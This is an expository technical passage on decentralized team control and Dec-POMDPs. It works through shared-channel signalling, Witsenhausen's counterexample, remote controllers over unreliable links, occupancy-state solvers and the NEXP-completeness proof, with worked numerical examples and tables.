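A longer version of the paper (Mahajan, 2018) applies the method to two senders that share a channel. Each sender has a buffer with room for one packet, and it can transmit only if it holds one. If exactly one sender transmits, the packet gets through and the team earns 1. If both transmit, the packets collide and both senders keep them. Write $n_t^i$ for the number of packets in sender $i$'s buffer and $w_t^i$ for the number that arrive during the slot, each either 0 or 1. Apart from the other traffic that Mahajan and Mannan allow on the channel, their equation for sender 1's buffer is

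$$n_{t+1}^1 = \min\{n_t^1 - a_t^1(1 - a_t^2) + w_t^1,\; 1\}.$$

The buffers are the local states, and packets arrive independently at the two senders, so the conditions hold. Each separate belief is a single number $q^i$, the probability that sender $i$ holds a packet. An empty sender cannot transmit, so a prescription only needs to specify whether a sender with a packet should transmit.

Suppose each sender has a 0.5 probability of starting with a packet, and an empty buffer has a 0.3 probability of refilling after each slot. We compare two plans for the first slot.

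If only sender 1 may send, the team's expected reward is 0.5, the probability that sender 1 has a packet. Whether or not sender 1 transmits, its buffer is empty at the end of the slot and refills with probability 0.3. Sender 2 keeps any packet it has and may receive one if it has none, so the probability that it has a packet becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

If both send when they can, exactly one transmits with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the team again earns 0.5. Silence means both buffers were empty. After a success, one sender has just emptied its buffer and the other's was already empty. So after silence or a success, each buffer is full at the next slot with probability 0.3. After a collision, both senders certainly hold a packet.

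| Plan for slot 1 | Outcome | Probability | Belief about sender 1 | Belief about sender 2 | Best expected reward in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sender 1 may send | silence | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Only sender 1 may send | success | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Both send if they can | silence | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Both send if they can | success | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
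| Both send if they can | collision | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column compares the prescriptions for slot 2. With beliefs of 0.3 and 0.65, letting only sender 2 send earns 0.65, while letting both send earns 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.56. When both beliefs are 0.3, letting one send earns 0.3, while letting both send earns 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. After a collision, one sender alone is certain to succeed, while two would collide again.

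Over two slots, the first plan therefore earns 0.5 + 0.65 = 1.15, and the second earns 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.065. Both plans leave an average of 0.95 packets in the buffers after slot 1, so the difference comes entirely from the beliefs. After a collision, two packets are waiting and only one can leave in the remaining slot.

### Three slots and more

With a third slot, the agents have time to send both packets after a collision, so the second plan becomes better. For each belief, the coordinator works out the best expected reward over the last two slots.

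- From beliefs of 0.3 and 0.65, it lets only sender 2 send. Sender 1's probability meanwhile rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the two slots earn 0.65 + 0.51 = 1.16.
- From 0.3 and 0.3, it lets both send. This earns 0.42 at once, then 1 after a collision (probability 0.09) or 0.42 otherwise, for a total of about 0.892.
- From 1 and 1, the senders go one after the other and earn 2.

Starting with sender 1 alone now gives 0.5 + 1.16 = 1.66, and starting with both gives 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.892 + 0.25 × 2, or about 1.669.

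Mahajan solves the dynamic programme exactly for senders with equal arrival rates over an infinite horizon. Hluchyj and Gallager proposed the optimal strategy in 1981 but compared it only with strategies of a particular type. In 1996, Ooi and Wornell computed a numerical upper bound that matched its performance. Mahajan can derive the optimum directly partly because the possible beliefs can be listed. Whenever a sender may transmit, its next belief is either the arrival probability or 1, and while it has to wait, its belief rises through a fixed sequence.

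If the arrival probability is about 0.347 or more, no strategy earns more per slot in the long run than taking turns. Below that, both senders should transmit when they can and, after a collision, send the two packets one at a time before going back to the usual rule. With an arrival probability of 0.3, taking turns earns 0.51 per slot, because each buffer has two chances to fill between its turns. The other strategy moves among four pairs of beliefs:

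| Beliefs about senders 1 and 2 | Who may send | Share of slots | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3 | both | 75.8% | 0.42 |
| 1, 1 | sender 1 | 8.1% | 1 |
| 0.3, 1 | sender 2 | 8.1% | 1 |
| 0.51, 0.3 | both | 8.1% | 0.504 |

The shares follow from the chance of a collision, which is 0.09 in the first row and 0.153 in the last. The average reward is about 0.520 per slot, slightly more than the agents would get by taking turns.

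AI researchers have used a version of this channel with unequal arrivals as a benchmark for Dec-POMDP algorithms. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) uses arrival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9, and a starting state in which only agent 1 has a message. Its best methods reach 9.1 with every size of controller tried. But if agent 1 always sends and agent 2 never does, the agents also earn 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9.1. If waiting messages stay in the queue, the agents can gain another 0.008 by letting agent 2 alone send in slot 24, when it almost certainly has a message. Agents therefore gain little from using common information in this form of the benchmark.

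### What an action tells the others

Suppose that in slot 1 sender 1 transmits and sender 2 is silent. If only sender 1 was allowed to transmit, the silence carries no information, and the probability that sender 2 has a packet in slot 2 is 0.65. If both senders were to transmit whenever they had a packet, the same silence means that sender 2 had none in slot 1, and the probability is 0.3. Silence is informative only if the senders know that sender 2 would have transmitted if it had a packet.

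The coordinator must therefore judge a prescription by what it will reveal through signalling as well as by what it earns now. With three slots, part of the reason for letting both senders transmit is that a collision, though it earns nothing, lets them schedule the next two slots perfectly. Mahajan stresses that the incentive to signal remains even though the local states are independent, because each agent could still choose better if it knew the others' states.

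A mobile phone network works in a similar way. A phone can register its location for a fee, and the network searches for it cell by cell when a call comes in. If the phone's prescription is to register whenever it enters certain cells, the network can search those cells last as long as the phone does not register.

Mahajan argues that signalling, which control theorists usually regard as a complication, can also make a problem simpler. In the channel example, suppose that both senders transmit in slot 1 if they can, but neither can hear the other. If sender 1 transmitted and its buffer is full in slot 2, either the packets collided or a new packet has arrived, and sender 1 should put the chance that sender 2 also has a packet at 0.84. If sender 1's buffer was instead empty in slot 1 and full in slot 2, that chance is 0.3. Sender 1 therefore has to remember its old buffer contents. If both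 senders can hear each other, they know whether there was a collision and no longer need the old contents.

The simplification depends both on everyone seeing the actions and on the local states meeting the stated conditions. If one sender's arrivals depended on the other's buffer, hearing every transmission would not make the buffers independent.

### Two queues and a threshold

In the channel example, a prescription is a yes-or-no choice. In *Signaling for Decentralized Routing in a Queueing Network*, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2014) solve a problem with far more possible prescriptions. Two service stations each have an agent and a queue of customers. At each step, an agent can send one of its customers to the other station. Each agent knows the length of its own queue and sees the transfers in both directions. Long queues are disproportionately costly, so the team wants to keep the two queues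 about equal in length.

Mahajan's three steps apply, so the agents need one belief for each queue. But a queue can have any length, and a prescription could have an agent send a customer at any set of lengths. Ouyang and Teneketzis prove that a simple threshold rule is optimal when the queues start out equal, and also for the long-run average. Each agent sends a customer if its queue is at least as long as the threshold, which is halfway between the shortest and longest lengths that the common information still allows.

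Suppose that, given the common information, each queue could have any length from 0 to 6, so the threshold is 3. Before the next decision, each queue can gain or lose at most one more customer through arrivals and completed service.

| Who sends a customer | Possible lengths after the transfers | Possible lengths at the next decision | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | both 0–2 | both 0–3 | 1.5 |
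| agent 1 only | queue 1: 2–5, queue 2: 1–3 | queue 1: 1–6, queue 2: 0–4 | 3 |
| both | both 3–6 | both 2–7 | 4.5 |

If both agents send a customer, the queue lengths stay the same. But the exchange changes what the agents do next, because each now knows that the other's queue has at least three customers. Each agent can work out the new threshold alone from the two ends of the range, without the full beliefs.

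### One node that everyone sees

In the *broadcast structure*, the agents see one another's actions no longer, but they all see the state of one central node. Wu and Lall (2010), in *A dynamic programming algorithm for decentralized Markov decision processes*, study a central node that can affect several outer nodes. Each outer node sees its own state and the central one, and it cannot affect any other node. With the central node as node 1, the states change according to

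$$s_{t+1}^1 = f_t^1(s_t^1, a_t^1, w_t^1), \qquad s_{t+1}^i = f_t^i(s_t^i, s_t^1, a_t^i, a_t^1, w_t^i) \quad \text{for } i > 1.$$

Nayyar and colleagues apply the coordinator approach here too. The common information is the history of the central state, $c_t = s_{1:t}^1$. The central agent has no private information, so its prescription is a single action, which the outer agents can work out themselves. As in action sharing, the outer agents can discard their past states, and the belief about the outer nodes splits into one factor per node.

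The outer agents cannot signal, because no other agent sees their states or actions and neither affects the central node. Their prescriptions still affect the common-information belief. Suppose the central node is a running power plant and an outer node is a battery that is full with probability 0.5. An empty battery recharges by the next step with probability 0.3. The battery is full at the next step with probability 0.3 if the prescription is to discharge when full, and with probability 0.65 if it is to hold the charge. These probabilities are the same as for the senders, but here the coordinator computes them without observing anything about the battery.

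With a single outer node, the central agent knows the common information and nothing else, so it can be the coordinator. Wu and Lall reduce this case to several single-agent POMDPs in *An Exact Dynamic Programming Solution for a Decentralized Two-Player Markov Decision Process*.

The belief can be split only because the influence is one-way. Suppose two batteries could affect the plant, and everyone could tell from its state that exactly one of them had discharged, but not which. If the prescription for both was to discharge when full, everyone would know that one battery had been full and the other empty. The beliefs about the two batteries would then no longer be independent, and the coordinator would need a joint belief again.

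## A remote controller on an unreliable link

If an agent observes only whether a battery is full or empty, the coordinator has few prescriptions to compare. But a prescription for an agent that observes a temperature or a position is a function on the real line, and there are infinitely many such functions. The search would be manageable if the coordinator could limit itself to linear prescriptions, $u = ax + b$, because it would then have only two numbers to choose.

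In a *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* problem, the next state is a linear function of the present state, the action and normally distributed noise, and the reward is minus a quadratic function of states and actions. A single agent's best action is then a linear function of its estimate of the state, so the restriction to linear strategies is harmless. In 1968, Witsenhausen showed that the best strategies for a team of two need not be linear.

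### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The starting state $x_0$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Agent 1 sees it exactly and moves it by $u_1$. Agent 2 sees the result through noise $v$, which has variance 1, and subtracts $u_2$:

$$x_1 = x_0 + u_1, \qquad y = x_1 + v, \qquad x_2 = x_1 - u_2.$$

The team's reward is $-k^2 u_1^2 - x_2^2$. Agent 1 knows the state but is penalized for moving it, while agent 2 can act without penalty but doesn't know the state's exact value. The agents have no common information. If agent 2 also knew $x_0$, it could work out $x_1$ and cancel it, and the team could achieve the maximum reward of zero.

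The most studied case has $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. If agent 1 does nothing, agent 2 still has an estimation error and the team earns about −0.962. If agent 1 cancels the whole state, the team earns −1. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that there are two best linear strategies in a family of cases that includes this one. Here both earn −0.96, with agent 1 removing about 4% of the state in one and about 96% in the other.

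In Witsenhausen's non-linear strategy, agent 1 signals to agent 2 through the state itself, by moving every positive state to 5 and every negative state to −5. If $x_0 = 3$, agent 1 moves the state by 2 and loses 0.04 × 4 = 0.16. Agent 2 then sees a number near 5, can be almost certain that the state is exactly 5, and subtracts 5. The expected reward is −0.404, and nearly all of this loss comes from the penalty on agent 1's moves.

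Levels of ±4 do better still, at about −0.365, because $x_0$ is on average about 4 away from 0, so agent 1 has to move it less. Adding more levels shortens the moves further but puts the levels closer together, so agent 2 confuses them more often. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* reports that seven steps were best in an earlier comparison of staircase strategies. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) reached −0.16692462, the best result known at the time, in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*.

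| Strategies for $k = 0.2$, $\sigma = 5$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Best linear | −0.960 |
| Two levels, ±5 | −0.404 |
| Two levels, ±4 | −0.365 |
| Kron and colleagues | −0.167 |
| Agent 2 also sees $x_0$ | 0 |

### What is known about the optimum

For the coordinator, the second step is easy. Once it has fixed agent 1's prescription, it knows the distribution of $x_1$, and agent 2 should subtract the average value of $x_1$ given $y$. The first step is the difficult one. The coordinator is in effect choosing a distribution $Q$ for $x_1$, and the best expected reward is

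$$J^* = \max_Q \left[ -k^2\, W^2(Q) - M(Q) \right].$$

Here $W^2(Q)$ is the smallest average squared move that turns the distribution of $x_0$ into $Q$, and $M(Q)$ is the average squared error of agent 2's best estimate. A normal distribution can be reached with small moves, but its values are hard to estimate through noise. Values concentrated on a few separate points are easier to estimate, but producing them takes larger moves.

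Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, start from this formula, which is due to Wu and Verdú, and prove exactly when linear strategies are optimal. If $\sigma \leq 1/2$, they are optimal for every $k$. If $\sigma$ is larger, they are optimal only when $k$ is at least

$$k_c = (2 - q)\sqrt{1 - q^2}, \qquad \text{where } 0 < q < 1 \text{ and } \sigma^2 q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1.$$

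For $\sigma = 5$, the threshold is about 1.98, so the standard case with $k = 0.2$ is far below it. Above the threshold, the penalty for moving the state outweighs the benefit of signalling.

Below the threshold, no formula built from finitely many polynomials, exponentials and logarithms can give agent 1's optimal strategy. Lu and Li show that under the optimal strategy, the ratio $x_1/x_0$ keeps varying between two different limits as $x_0$ grows, whereas under any such formula it would eventually settle. Simple strategies may still come very close to the optimum. Lu and Li also cite Mitter and Sahai's proof that, for suitable values of $k$ and $\sigma$, the best linear strategies can have a loss arbitrarily many times that of strategies that round the state to fixed levels.

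Zhu and Başar wrote in November 2026 that no closed-form solution was known. They study longer chains, in which each agent sees a noisy version of the state its predecessor left. If every agent except the last uses a linear strategy, the variance of the state summarises the past for later agents. Even so, they found three local optima in one case with three agents. If those agents can use nonlinear strategies, the variance is not enough, because the next agent can exploit the whole shape of the state's distribution.

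### When the listener already knows

An information structure is *partially nested* if, whenever one agent's action affects what a second agent sees, the second agent also knows everything the first agent knew when it acted. Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear strategies are optimal for linear-quadratic-Gaussian teams with this property.

The second agent knows the first agent's strategy and data, so it can work out the first agent's action and subtract the action's effect from its own observation. The remainder depends only on the starting state and the noise, which no strategy can change. The first agent has nothing to signal, because the second agent already has its data. The problem reduces to a one-step team problem with normally distributed signals, for which linear strategies are optimal.

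Sharing with a one-step delay is partially nested if an action takes one step to affect what others observe, but sharing with a longer delay may not be. Witsenhausen's problem is not partially nested because $u_1$ affects $y$ but agent 2 never learns $x_0$.

Partial nesting is sufficient but not necessary for linear strategies to be optimal. Lu and Li report that Bansal and Başar proved linear strategies are also optimal in a family of problems like Witsenhausen's if the reward contains no product of the two agents' actions. Witsenhausen's reward contains such a product in the term $-(x_0 + u_1 - u_2)^2$.

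### Local agents and a remote agent

Asghari, Ouyang and Nayyar (2016), in *Optimal Local and Remote Controllers with Unreliable Uplink Channels*, solve a problem that is not partially nested but still has a simple optimum. It has $N$ separate systems, which control theorists call *plants*. Each plant has a local agent, and a single remote agent can act on all of them. In a large building, for example, the plants might be rooms with their own heaters, and the remote agent might run the central air conditioning. The state of plant $n$ changes according to

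$$x_{t+1}^n = A^n x_t^n + B^n u_t^n + D^n u_t^0 + w_t^n,$$

where $u_t^n$ is the local action, $u_t^0$ is the remote action, $w_t^n$ is noise with mean 0, and $A^n$, $B^n$ and $D^n$ are fixed numbers or matrices. The reward is minus a quadratic function of all the states and actions, so it can link the plants to one another.

At each step, local agent $n$ sees its plant's state $x_t^n$ exactly and sends it to the remote agent. The link fails with probability $p^n$, independently of everything else, so the remote agent receives $z_t^n$, which is either $x_t^n$ or nothing. The remote agent then uses a perfect return channel to tell every local agent what it has received and its own previous action. The agents act after this exchange.

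The common information is everything the remote agent knows:

$$c_t = \{z_{1:t},\; u_{1:t-1}^0\}.$$

The remote agent has no private information, so it can serve as the coordinator. A local agent's private information includes all its past states and actions, but the agent can discard everything except its current state $x_t^n$. As in Mahajan's model of action sharing, the plants' states are independent given the common information. This holds even though the local actions are hidden here, because each affects only its own plant, and the remote action, which affects all the plants, is common information.

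The coordinator must still choose a function from $x_t^n$ to $u_t^n$ for each local agent. Asghari and colleagues split each local action into its average given the common information, $\bar u_t^n$, which is an ordinary number or vector, and a deviation that depends on $x_t^n$ and averages to zero.

### One step by hand

Suppose there is one plant and one step. Its state $x$ has mean $m$, which both agents know, but only the local agent sees $x$. The local agent chooses $u_L$, the remote agent chooses $u_R$, and the team receives

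$$-(x + u_L + u_R)^2 - u_L^2 - u_R^2.$$

Write $x = m + e$ and $u_L = \bar u + d$, where $e$ is the part of the state that only the local agent knows and $d$ is the deviation in its action. Both $e$ and $d$ average to zero, so the products of common and private terms average to zero as well. The expected reward is therefore

$$-\left[(m + \bar u + u_R)^2 + \bar u^2 + u_R^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(e + d)^2 + d^2\right].$$

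The first bracket contains only quantities that both agents can compute. It is smallest when $\bar u = u_R = -m/3$, so the two agents share the work of correcting the mean equally. The second bracket contains only the private part, and it can be rewritten as

$$(e + d)^2 + d^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + 2\left(d + \tfrac{1}{2}e\right)^2.$$

No strategy can change the first term on the right, and the second disappears if $d = -e/2$. This choice also averages to zero, as required. The optimal strategies are

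$$u_R = -\frac{m}{3}, \qquad u_L = -\frac{m}{3} - \frac{x - m}{2}.$$

With $m = 4$ and $x = 6$, the remote agent chooses −4/3 and the local agent chooses −4/3 − 1 = −7/3. The remaining state is 7/3, and the reward is about −12.67. If both agents had seen $x$, each would have chosen −2, for a reward of −12.

The local agent corrects a third of the mean but half of the private part, because no other agent helps correct the private part. If it used $-x/3 = -2$, as it would if the remote agent could also see $x$, the reward would fall to about −12.89.

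The best $d$ among all possible functions is linear. The calculation used only the mean of $x$, so $x$ need not be normally distributed. The result for many steps likewise holds for any noise with mean 0 and finite variance.

### How the common estimate moves

Over many steps, the mean $m$ becomes the *common estimate* $\hat x_t^n$, the average value of $x_t^n$ given $c_t$. Every agent can compute it using the rule

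$$\hat x_{t+1}^n = \begin{cases} x_{t+1}^n & \text{if the link delivers,} \\ A^n \hat x_t^n + B^n \bar u_t^n + D^n u_t^0 & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

If the link works, the estimate resets to the true state and the local agent has no private information left. If the link fails, everyone updates the old estimate using the model, the remote action and the average local action. The failure carries no information about the state because it does not depend on it, unlike silence on the shared radio channel, which could show that a sender had no packet.

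The optimal strategies have the same form as in the one-step example. Let $\hat x_t$ contain the estimates for all the plants. Then

$$(u_t^0, \bar u_t^1, \ldots, \bar u_t^N) = K_t \hat x_t, \qquad u_t^n = \bar u_t^n + \tilde K_t^n (x_t^n - \hat x_t^n).$$

The remote action is linear in the common estimates. Each local action adds a correction for the difference between the plant's true state and its common estimate. $K_t$ is the matrix a single agent would use if it saw every state and chose every action. In the one-step example, $K_t$ contains −1/3 for each agent, and $\tilde K$ is −1/2.

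The one-step example can be extended to two steps. The state changes by $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_L + u_R + w_t$, and the team loses $u_L^2 + u_R^2$ at each step and the square of the final state at the end. At step 2, the best strategies are those of the one-step example. With them, the team loses one third of the squared common estimate and half of the squared private error, plus a noise term that no strategy can change.

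At step 1, the local agent must allow for what the link may do next. If the link delivers at step 2, whatever private error remains becomes common, and the remote agent will help to correct it. Each squared unit of error passed on to step 2 therefore loses, on average,

$$\Pi = \frac{1-p}{3} + \frac{p}{2},$$

and the local agent should correct a share $\Pi/(1 + \Pi)$ of its private error now. This share is 1/4 if the link is sure to work at step 2, 5/17 if it works half the time, and 1/3 if it is sure to fail. The less reliable the link, the more the local agent should correct at once. The failure rate has no effect on how the agents treat the common estimate, and at step 1 each of them removes a fifth of it.

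Suppose $p = 1/2$, the common estimate at step 1 is 4 and the true state is 6. The remote agent chooses −0.8, and the local agent chooses −0.8 − (5/17) × 2, or about −1.39. Without a delivery, the next common estimate will be 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4. Suppose the actions and the noise bring the true state to 4.2.

| At step 2 | Link delivers | Link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Common estimate | 4.2 | 2.4 |
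| Private error | 0 | 1.8 |
| Remote action | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Local action | −1.4 | −1.7 |

If the link fails, the remote agent does too little and the local agent makes up part of the difference.

### Why linear strategies survive

The problem is not partially nested. A local action at step $t-1$ affects $x_t^n$, which the remote agent sees if the link works at step $t$. But if the link failed at step $t-1$, the remote agent does not know the state $x_{t-1}^n$ on which the local agent based that action.

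Asghari and colleagues argue that if the pattern of failed transmissions were fixed in advance, the problem would be partially nested, so one would expect linear strategies to be optimal. They present their theorem as extending this to failures the agents discover as they happen. The argument is sound if the link always works or always fails. But if a delivery follows a failure, the remote agent receives $x_t^n$ without ever learning $x_{t-1}^n$, so the problem is not partially nested even if everyone knew the pattern beforehand.

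The missing data do not matter once the remote agent knows the new state, because the old state has no further effect on the plant or the reward. The local agent therefore has no reason to signal. The remote agent learns the state exactly when the link works, whatever the local agent did, and learns nothing from the local agent's action when the link fails. In Witsenhausen's problem, by contrast, agent 2 always receives a noisy observation of the state, and agent 1 can make the state easier to infer. If the unreliable link added noise to every message instead of losing some of them, the local agent would also have a reason to move its plant to states that are easy to tell apart.

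The coordinator's dynamic programme reflects this difference. Its belief about each plant can be any distribution with a finite variance, but if each plant's state is a single number, the value function is

$$V_t = -\hat x_t^\top P_t\, \hat x_t - \sum_n \tilde P_t^n\, \mathrm{Var}(x_t^n \mid c_t) - e_t.$$

The first term is a quadratic function of the common estimates, the second is a weighted sum of the variances of the private errors, and $e_t$ accounts for future noise. Nothing else about the distribution's shape matters. The variances affect the team's expected reward but not the best actions.

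Nayyar and colleagues proved the coordinator theorem for finite sets, where a best prescription always exists. With real numbers, there might be no best prescription, or the rule that selects one for each belief might be so irregular that its expected reward is undefined. Asghari and colleagues rule out both problems by finding the value function explicitly and checking that the resulting strategies are valid.

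Afshari and Mahajan (2019), in *Optimal local and remote controllers with unreliable uplink channels*, derive the optimal strategies without a dynamic programme. They split every state and action into a common estimate and a private error, then complete the square at each step, as in the one-step example. The expected total loss is then a sum of squares plus a term that no strategy can change, and the optimal strategies make every square zero. This proves them optimal among all strategies, including non-linear ones.

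Afshari and Mahajan also point out that the actions are linear in the common estimate but not in the data. Each delivery replaces the estimate's old value, so an old message's effect on the current action depends on which later messages arrived.

### What the solution takes to run

The agents can compute all the matrices $K_t$ and $\tilde K_t^n$ before they start, so they only need to update the estimates while acting. Asghari and colleagues measured how long it took to compute the matrices for 100 random problems with 1,000 steps, three-dimensional states and links that failed half the time. They compared this with the time needed if the links never failed, which would make the problem equivalent to one with a single agent.

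| Local agents | Unreliable links | Perfect links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 s | 0.10 s |
| 10 | 1.19 s | 0.44 s |
| 100 | 32.4 s | 26.0 s |
| 1,000 | 5.3 hours | 5.1 hours |

With 1,000 local agents, splitting the information adds less than 4% to the computing time. Most of the computing time is spent on the matrix $P_t$, which covers all the plants together and which a single agent would also need.

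Local agent $n$ uses only its own state, the common estimate $\hat x_t^n$ of that state and its average action $\bar u_t^n$. The remote agent can calculate the last two and send them instead of all the common information, so the message to each local agent stays the same size however many plants there are.

The local agents need to know whether their messages arrived, and Afshari and Mahajan call this critical to the result. In the two-step example, a local agent without this knowledge could not tell whether the common estimate was 4.2 or 2.4, and so could not tell whether the remote agent would choose −1.4 or −0.8.

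## Agents that share nothing while they act

In the remote-control problem, every delivery over the link turned private information into common information. Suppose instead that the link never works and that the agents observe nothing in common. The common information $c_t$ is then always empty, and each agent's private information is its whole history. The coordinator theorem still holds, but the common-information belief can depend only on the earlier prescriptions:

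$$\Pi_t(s, p) = P(s_t = s,\; p_t = p \mid \gamma_1, \ldots, \gamma_{t-1}).$$

The coordinator chose those prescriptions itself, so it can calculate $\Pi_2$, $\Pi_3$ and so on before anyone acts. Because it never receives new information, it gains nothing by waiting and fixes the whole plan at the start, as in the designer's approach.

### The occupancy state

*Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) calls this distribution the *occupancy state*, $\xi_t$. For the two rescuers, whose signals are right with probability 0.8, it has eight entries.

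| Victim | Both signals "left" | Only rescuer 1's "left" | Only rescuer 2's "left" | Both "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Right door | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8. This table is only for planning. While acting, each rescuer needs only its own history and its own part of the plan.

The multi-agent tiger problem (Dec-Tiger), a standard test problem, shows the effect of earlier prescriptions. Two agents face two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent listens or opens a door. If both listen, each gets a private reading of the tiger's position that is correct with probability 0.85. If either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and that step's readings carry no information. An agent that only listened cannot tell that this has happened.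 The team's rewards are as follows.

| | Other agent listens | Other opens treasure door | Other opens tiger door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens | −2 | 9 | −101 |
| Opens treasure door | 9 | 20 | −100 |
| Opens tiger door | −101 | −100 | −50 |

If both agents listen at step 1, the four entries for a tiger on the left are 0.361, 0.064, 0.064 and 0.011. If agent 2 opens a door instead, all eight entries are 0.125.

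With three steps, the best plan is for both agents to listen twice. Each agent then opens the opposite door if its two readings agree and listens again if they conflict. Each agent has two correct readings with probability 0.7225, two wrong ones with probability 0.0225 and one of each with probability 0.255. The last step is therefore worth 9.19 on average, and the whole plan is worth 5.19. A fourth step lowers the best total to 4.80, because the agents cannot stop early. They use the extra step for a third reading and open a door only if all three agree.

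### A deterministic problem with a convex value function

The coordinator moves from one occupancy state to the next by the rule

$$\xi_{t+1}(s', (p, a, o)) = \mathbf{1}[a = \gamma_t(p)] \sum_s \xi_t(s, p)\, P(s', o \mid s, a),$$

where $(p, a, o)$ is the agents' old histories extended by their latest actions and observations. Nothing in this step is random. Each set of prescriptions leads from one occupancy state to exactly one other, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of the entries:

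$$V_t(\xi) = \max_\gamma \left[\sum_{s,p} \xi(s,p)\, r(s, \gamma(p)) + V_{t+1}(\xi')\right],$$

where $\xi'$ is the next occupancy state. Dibangoye and colleagues thus turn a Dec-POMDP into a deterministic Markov decision process, a problem whose single decision-maker always knows the current state. They prove that its solution is team-optimal in the original problem. As Garrido-Merchán points out, the reduction is exact but needs the full model, since nobody can update $\xi_t$ without the transition and observation probabilities.

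The value function is piecewise linear and convex, like the coordinator's in general. The rescuers show why this shape is useful. Suppose that neither hears the alarm and that there is a fire with probability $f$. If both follow their signals, they earn $5.36 - 5.76f$ on average. If both always go left, they earn 0. No other pair of prescriptions does better than both of these, so

$$V(f) = \max(5.36 - 5.76f,\; 0).$$

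When this function is unknown, a solver can still bound it from below and above. Any plan it has evaluated gives a straight line that never rises above $V$, so a plan found for one value of $f$ also gives a lower bound at every other value. Because $V$ is convex, the straight line joining any two of its points is an upper bound between them. If $V(0) = 5.36$ and $V(1) = 0$, then $V(0.5)$ is at most 2.68. Computing the best prescriptions at $f = 0.5$ gives 2.48, which makes the two bounds equal at that point and tightens them nearby.

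*Point-based* solvers repeat this only for occupancy states that good plans might reach. FB-HSVI, built by Dibangoye and colleagues, starts from the initial occupancy state and repeatedly chooses the prescriptions that look best under the upper bound. At the end of the task, it works back along the same path, improving the bounds. If it is stopped early, the gap between the bounds at the initial occupancy state shows how far its plan could be from optimal.

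The occupancy states themselves soon become too large to store. After nine rounds of listening, each tiger agent has 512 possible histories, and $\xi_t$ has 524,288 entries. FB-HSVI merges two histories of an agent if they imply the same probabilities for the hidden state and the other agents' histories. The order of the readings doesn't matter here, so each agent has only ten distinct cases, and 200 entries are enough.

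Choosing the prescriptions also takes a lot of computation. An agent that has listened twice has four possible histories and three actions, which makes 81 prescriptions per agent and 6,561 pairs. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) splits this choice into two planning steps, choosing agent 1's prescription first and agent 2's second, though the agents still act at the same time. For any one linear piece of the value function, the planner can then pick the best action for each history separately, which takes 4 × 3 = 12 comparisons. The computation needed to improve the value function at one point falls from doubly exponential to polynomial, but the plan has twice as many steps, and the number of histories still grows exponentially.

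### Why the difficulty cannot go away

In a small example, two agents each choose one of two actions at every step and then receive one of two possible observations. With three steps, an agent needs one action for the start, one for each of the two possible first observations, and one for each of the four possible sequences of two observations. These seven choices give $2^7 = 128$ strategies per agent and 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs of strategies.

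| Steps | Choices per agent | Pairs of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 4.6 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 8 × 10^615 |

A lone agent's strategies multiply in a similar way, but a belief makes most of them irrelevant, so a long list of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. For teams, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, online copy 2013, journal version 2002) proves the difficulty. It shows that deciding whether two or more agents can reach a given expected reward within a number of steps smaller than the number of hidden states is *NEXP-complete*. This means that the problem is NEXP-hard and belongs to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

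It belongs to NEXP because a computer can write down a proposed set of strategies and calculate its expected reward in exponential time. To show that it is as hard as any other problem in NEXP, Bernstein and colleagues translate a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle gives a few types of square tile, rules about which types may be neighbours, and the side length $n$ of a square grid. The task is to decide whether the tiles can fill the grid without breaking a rule, starting with a fixed type in the upper left corner. This puzzle is NEXP-complete because a short description can specify an enormous grid.

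The Dec-POMDP works like an interrogation of two suspects in separate rooms.

1. The environment picks two cells at random, one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the digits of the first cell, and agent 2 sees only those of the second.
2. The hidden state does not record the cells, which would take too many states. It keeps the latest digit, a count of the digits so far, and just enough to tell at the end whether the cells are identical or adjacent and whether the first is the corner.
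3. Each agent names a tile type for its cell.
4. The team loses 1 if the answers break a rule, or if the agents name different types for the same cell. Otherwise it loses nothing.

If a valid tiling exists, both agents can memorise it and never lose. Conversely, agents that never lose must have the same answer for every cell, and those answers must form a valid tiling. The team can therefore earn an expected reward of 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

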